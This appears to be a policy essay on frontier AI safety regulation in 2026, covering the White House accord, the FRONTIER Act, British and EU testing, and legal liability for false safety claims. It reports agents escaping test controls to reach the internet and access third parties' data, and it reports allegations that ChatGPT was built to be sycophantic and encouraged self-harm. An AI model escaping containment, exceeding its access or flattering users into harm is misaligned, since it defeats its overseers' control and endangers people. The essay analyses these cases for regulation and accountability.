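On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls, staff with the power to oversee them, independent external audits, and an independent board-level committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

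The four points cover how a company supervises itself and set no test that a model must pass before launch, though outside audits would be an improvement for some of these companies. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start".

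### The FRONTIER bill would add auditors and an emergency brake

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would require a report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with, deploying" it, as California does. It would also add duties based on a developer's size over the previous three years.

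| Developer | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register, follow a published safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
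| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The coding agent's maker, which escaped California's framework requirement, would count as large under this bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI. It could then not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration. To register, the company would file details of its owners, offices and contacts and pay a fee, but nobody would examine the model first.

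The annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. The company would choose the auditor, but the auditor could not have a financial interest in the company or be paid according to what it found. The licensed verifiers would have the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions were adequate, including for internal use of its models. They would have to report at least every six months. New models can come out less than three months apart, so a verifier that reported only every six months could miss a whole model between reports.

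A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer never made. This would encourage verifiers to look hard for problems, but also to list every conceivable one, and serious warnings could get lost among minor ones.

The bill's standard for acceptable risk is also open to objection. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster:

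0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion of expected harm

The model would pass, because the expected harm is only half the benefit. Many people would reject a 1% chance of a disaster that large, especially if they received few of the benefits. A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would protect them better, though it could also block a model with enormous benefits.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the bill's strongest power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day for each violation.

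Under the bill, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas American drug law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A model with unclear test results would therefore normally stay on the market. That may be reasonable for an emergency power, which a hostile official could otherwise use to ruin a company, but the bill would not require developers to prove safety before release.

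The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind they want to displace. Developers would get a single set of rules and the public would get the verifiers and the emergency power, but states could no longer try something stricter, such as the ban that New York dropped.

OpenAI supports the independent audits the bill would require (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But by 9 September the House had only referred the bill to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two other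 AI safety bills.

### Britain tests by invitation

No British law obliges companies to use the UK AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced government testers. The institute tests models before and after release, but only with the developers' cooperation. The Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government has not introduced such a law. The government gained powers in 2026 to make some AI safety rules, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them by October.

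The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British AI safety rules. One is the lack of safety evidence before release. The government also has no definition of acceptable risk, no legal right to examine a model, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no power to halt a deployment. The other gaps concern internal use, incident reporting, irreversible releases, liability and whistleblowers.

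These gaps are connected. A right to examine a model would achieve little if officials had no power to act on what they found, and they could only use a power to halt deployment arbitrarily without a definition of acceptable risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when officials and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept.

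Britain would find such a law harder to enforce than the EU or the United States would. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a company could respond to a strict rule by launching everywhere except Britain. British users would then not get the product, and an attacker abroad could still use it against a British hospital.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has so far preferred international agreement. On 30 November he called for four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, adds that the Institute will publish details of new international standards and is offering to evaluate companies' models. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. None of this yet requires developers to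 submit models for testing.

### Should testing become compulsory?

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have written a bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that also give the federal government a role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports. In September, the European Commission called for proof of safety.

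Microsoft joined them in December. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that government testing of the most advanced models "should be required before release" because these models may have abilities nobody has seen before, and governments have expertise and secret information that private testers lack. Less advanced models would get less outside scrutiny. Microsoft also wants governments to have legal authority ready in advance to demand more safeguards or restrict access to computing power.

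The proposal is notable because it comes from a large AI company, but it leaves open the hardest decision, which is whether to block a model. Microsoft writes that testing must "inform" decisions about what may proceed. A government could test a model, dislike the results and still have no rule for what to do next. Microsoft does want governments to set safety standards, which could supply that rule if they included pass marks.

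The Trump administration opposes this approach. Trump promised in September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and on 19 November told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. At the signing of the accord, he also argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. Outside examination is difficult, but METR and the UK AI Security Institute have both found serious problems that way, so the models' complexity is a better argument for hiring skilled examiners than for having none.

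A more convincing objection is that the tests aren't ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress enacted such requirements now, companies might have to pass tests that measure the wrong thing.

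*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, warns that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but that people may be hurt if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to deal with this dilemma. The law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials ways to check some of what they report. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules.

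Some contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in the outcome. One now works at Anthropic, an adviser to the project works at OpenAI, and another contributor works at the California office that receives reports under SB 53. Their case is still reasonable for a first law, and they don't present it as a permanent alternative to stricter rules. They expect California to need better evaluations and fuller incident reports.

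This approach works only as well as its verification, and SB 53 does not give California the right to run its own tests on a model. Anthropic privately doubted its "not yet" answer about research speed, and the public learned this only because the company had let METR read the private report. A company could avoid such a correction by not inviting an outside reviewer.

Before setting pass marks, a government could require developers to give its testers the release version of each frontier model, with and without safeguards, for at least 20 working days. It could then publish a summary of the findings. This would not depend on an agreed way to measure every risk, and it would produce the evidence that the Carnegie contributors want. Pass marks could follow for the dangers that testers understand best, probably starting with cyberattacks. The government would also need the power to delay a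 release if the results were alarming. Otherwise, a developer could ignore the findings and release the model on schedule.

The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule and status | Timing | Tester | Threshold | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Under the Code, assessment before the model reaches the market; full report up to 15 business days later | The developer, normally with outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | The developer's own limits, which officials can challenge | The Commission can ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall, and can fine a refusal |
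| California SB 53, in force | Report before or at deployment | The developer, with outsiders as its framework provides | The developer's own | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report before or at deployment | The developer, with outsiders as its framework provides | The developer's own | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual audits from 2028, not tied to a launch | Independent auditors check the developer | Apparently the developer's own | Apparently none |
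| China's generative AI measures, in force | Before a covered service opens to the public | The company, followed by official review | Fixed pass marks, mainly for content | The regulator can withhold registration |
| US voluntary testing framework, complete since August 2026 | Before release | The government, if the developer agrees | No binding limit | None |
| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | Not tied to a launch | The company and external auditors | No common limit | None outside the company |
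| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Report before or at deployment; verifiers report at least every six months | The developer, with licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| UK practice, no frontier AI statute | Before and after release, by agreement | The UK AI Security Institute | None in law | None |

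## What follows when a safety claim is false or unsupported?

Few of the governments in that table can stop a release, but a company may still face consequences for what it said about the product. In the United States, both officials and investors can act against a false or unsupported safety claim.

### The evidence must come first

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against deceptive advertising. Under its policy statement on substantiation, advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it, whether the claim is stated or implied. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025) describes objective claims as ones that can be measured or otherwise proven true or false.

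The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. ANA (2024), an American advertisers' association, lists factors including the consequences if the claim is false, the ease of getting evidence and, usually most important, the amount that experts in the field think reasonable. A coding agent can do serious damage and its maker can easily run test sessions, so the maker should need a lot of evidence for a safety claim.

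According to the FTC, a company must have at least the evidence it says it has. "Demonstrated to be safe" is therefore a riskier phrase than "safe", because it implies to customers that a demonstration took place.

Under this rule, a company must have its evidence when it makes the claim, a date that NIST left open. Suppose a company advertises on 1 March that its agent loses work in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions, when it has run only 40,000 test sessions without a loss. By 15 March, customers have run 300,000 sessions without a loss. The claim now has support and may have been true all along, but the company still lacked a reasonable basis when it made the claim. The FTC sometimes considers later evidence, for example when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, but later tests don't undo the original violation.

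The FTC applied the rule to an AI product in April 2025, in a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was built for academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any future claim about the tool's effectiveness when it makes the claim. The coding agent's maker could make the same mistake by testing the agent on small practice projects and advertising it to hospitals.

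However, the rule requires a company to have evidence when it makes a safety claim, not when it releases a system. A company that made no safety claim, even an implied one, could launch an untested agent without breaking the rule.

### When "safe" is only a boast

A company accused of making an unsupported claim may reply that the claim was puffery, a boast so vague that no sensible customer would rely on it. "The coding agent you'll love" is puffery, but "loses work in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions" is a factual claim because session records could prove it false.

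Calling a model "safe" could be a factual claim or an opinion. ISO/IEC's definition compares the remaining risk with a tolerable level, so a company that never states that level can argue that there is nothing to disprove. But the FTC treats safety as important to people's buying decisions, and a customer may reasonably take "safe" to mean that somebody has checked.

Whether a safety statement amounts to a promise often depends on its wording and where it appears. A company that writes "we care deeply about safety" on its recruitment page has promised very little. If it describes an agent as "safe to use on live databases" beside the price, it names a use and invites the customer to rely on the claim. The claim would be even harder to defend if the company's own logs showed that the agent had damaged live databases.

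### California's ban on false statements about catastrophe

SB 53 covers statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they appear in an advertisement. According to the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, frontier developers may not make "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate how they carry out their safety frameworks.

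The law exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", and a developer has to meet both conditions. Suppose the coding agent's maker announces that its model could not help anyone shut down a power grid. If the company tested this thoroughly and an unusually skilled attacker later proved it wrong, the exemption should apply. If its executives sincerely believed the statement but nobody had run a test, the statement was made in good faith but probably wasn't reasonable.

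Legislators added this exemption while the bill was going through the legislature, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue from July to September at almost $17 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine. The fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so our company, with revenue of $300 million, would break the law by lying about catastrophic risk but would not face this penalty.

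In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI disagreed, saying the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The dispute was partly about how to read a document OpenAI had written, which shows how vague wording in a framework can later help the developer.

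### Misleading people and endangering them

California sued OpenAI in November under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The summary in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public", and a company could be guilty of either one alone.

If the coding agent's maker says that outsiders tested the agent when nobody did, it has misled customers even if the agent never deletes a file. If it instead warns them honestly that about two customers a day will lose work, a hospital that loses work can't easily say it was misled. The hospital might still argue that nobody should have sold such a product, and the warning is only a partial defence against that argument.

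On 14 October, eight states (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to adequately disclose known risks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, made both allegations in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), saying, "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice".

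OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a better answer to the charge that ChatGPT is unsafe than to the charge that OpenAI misled people. To judge the second charge, a court would need to know what OpenAI said, what it knew at the time and how ordinary users understood its statements. Protections OpenAI introduced in August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens can't show that an earlier statement was accurate.

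The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. A court that agreed would impose a version of "demonstrated to be safe" on one company, and would face the questions about method and threshold that NIST left open.

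California's suit of 16 November concerns testing rather than a product on sale, and centres on the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices. The most specific allegation about honesty, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap alone doesn't prove deception, because much depends on whether OpenAI had suggested that its public list was complete.

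OpenAI gave its account of the break-in on 26 August, before the suit. It acknowledged that its models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the incident had not affected customer data, but Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but readers could easily have thought it meant that nobody's data was involved.

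California wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. Suppose it counted each of the 53 incidents that make up the gap:

53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000

If it instead counted one violation for each of a million people who read a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion. California and the eight states still have to prove their allegations.

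### What a company tells its investors

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale required it to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, describing the company and its risks. The main US rule against securities fraud, reproduced in *ESG Securities Fraud* (2022), forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the sale of shares. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if that makes other statements misleading.

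Investors who sue under that rule have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. A separate, stricter law covers registration statements, and it can make a company liable for an important error even if the error was honest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for a registration statement's contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

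Investors have sued under securities law over claims about physical safety before. In 2015 a dam collapsed at a Brazilian iron mine part-owned by the mining company Vale. Investors sued over Vale's earlier statements about safety and risk, and *ESG Securities Fraud* records a $25 million settlement. After another Vale dam collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people, the SEC accused Vale of misleading investors about its dams, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle.

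Successive versions of Anthropic's S-1 show how this pressure can affect wording. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three of them. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. The addition matters because a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on that ground because Facebook had described misuse of users' data as only a possibility.

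In the 10 November version of its filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its research-speed threshold and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, since the card describes one model and the filing describes where the company expects its research to go. But he found no separate announcement of the filing's conclusion. A customer who read only the system card would have missed the more worrying statement.

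Anthropic also didn't say in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, so an investor who later felt misled would struggle to show that the forecast was wrong.

The State of AI, a news site, argues that a prospectus makes candour riskier, because a company that once gained a reputation for honesty by discussing extinction now does so under legal liability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a warning that broad is easy to give, since it protects the company without specifying how likely the danger is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

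Securities law is a poor substitute for consumer protection. It compensates people who lost money on shares, and a few customers losing their files each day would hardly matter to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Does liability teach companies to say less?

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The worry is reasonable. In a case about an overly agreeable chatbot, a state's lawyers would want to quote OpenAI's admission that it had no launch test for sycophancy. A customer could also challenge dozens of facts in the coding agent's detailed safety claim, but almost none if a rival writes only "built with safety in mind".

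The FTC's test for advertising claims already takes the consequences of a false claim into account. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* gives the example of cereal advertisements with health information. Their success led competitors to follow, and the public learned more about food. Little harm would have followed if the information had been wrong, so demanding very strong proof could have done the public more harm than good. This is a good argument for leniency about cereal advertisements, but a false assurance that a coding agent can't attack hospitals could do far more harm.

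The best reply to the objection is that a developer can't stay silent where the law requires disclosure, as California's already does and New York's will from January. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and forbids materially false or misleading statements in them. Officials could compare these summaries with the developer's public statements. If Anthropic admitted in a summary that it might have exceeded a factor of two but told the public "not yet", they could ask why.

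Even when disclosure is mandatory, a developer can reveal little by publishing a thin framework and redacting details on grounds such as trade secrets or cybersecurity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the law provides no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and does not require them to reduce a catastrophic risk once they have found it.

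If lawmakers required a common reporting format, they would also reduce the chilling effect, because a careful company would no longer risk more lawsuits than a vague one. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect a company's honest estimates of catastrophic risk, if it corrects them when new evidence arrives.

False statements would still be hard to detect from outside the company. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who report them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that staff can now tell the authorities if a large developer has misrepresented its framework or isn't following it. An engineer who knew that a promised month of testing had lasted four days could report it without waiting for an accident.
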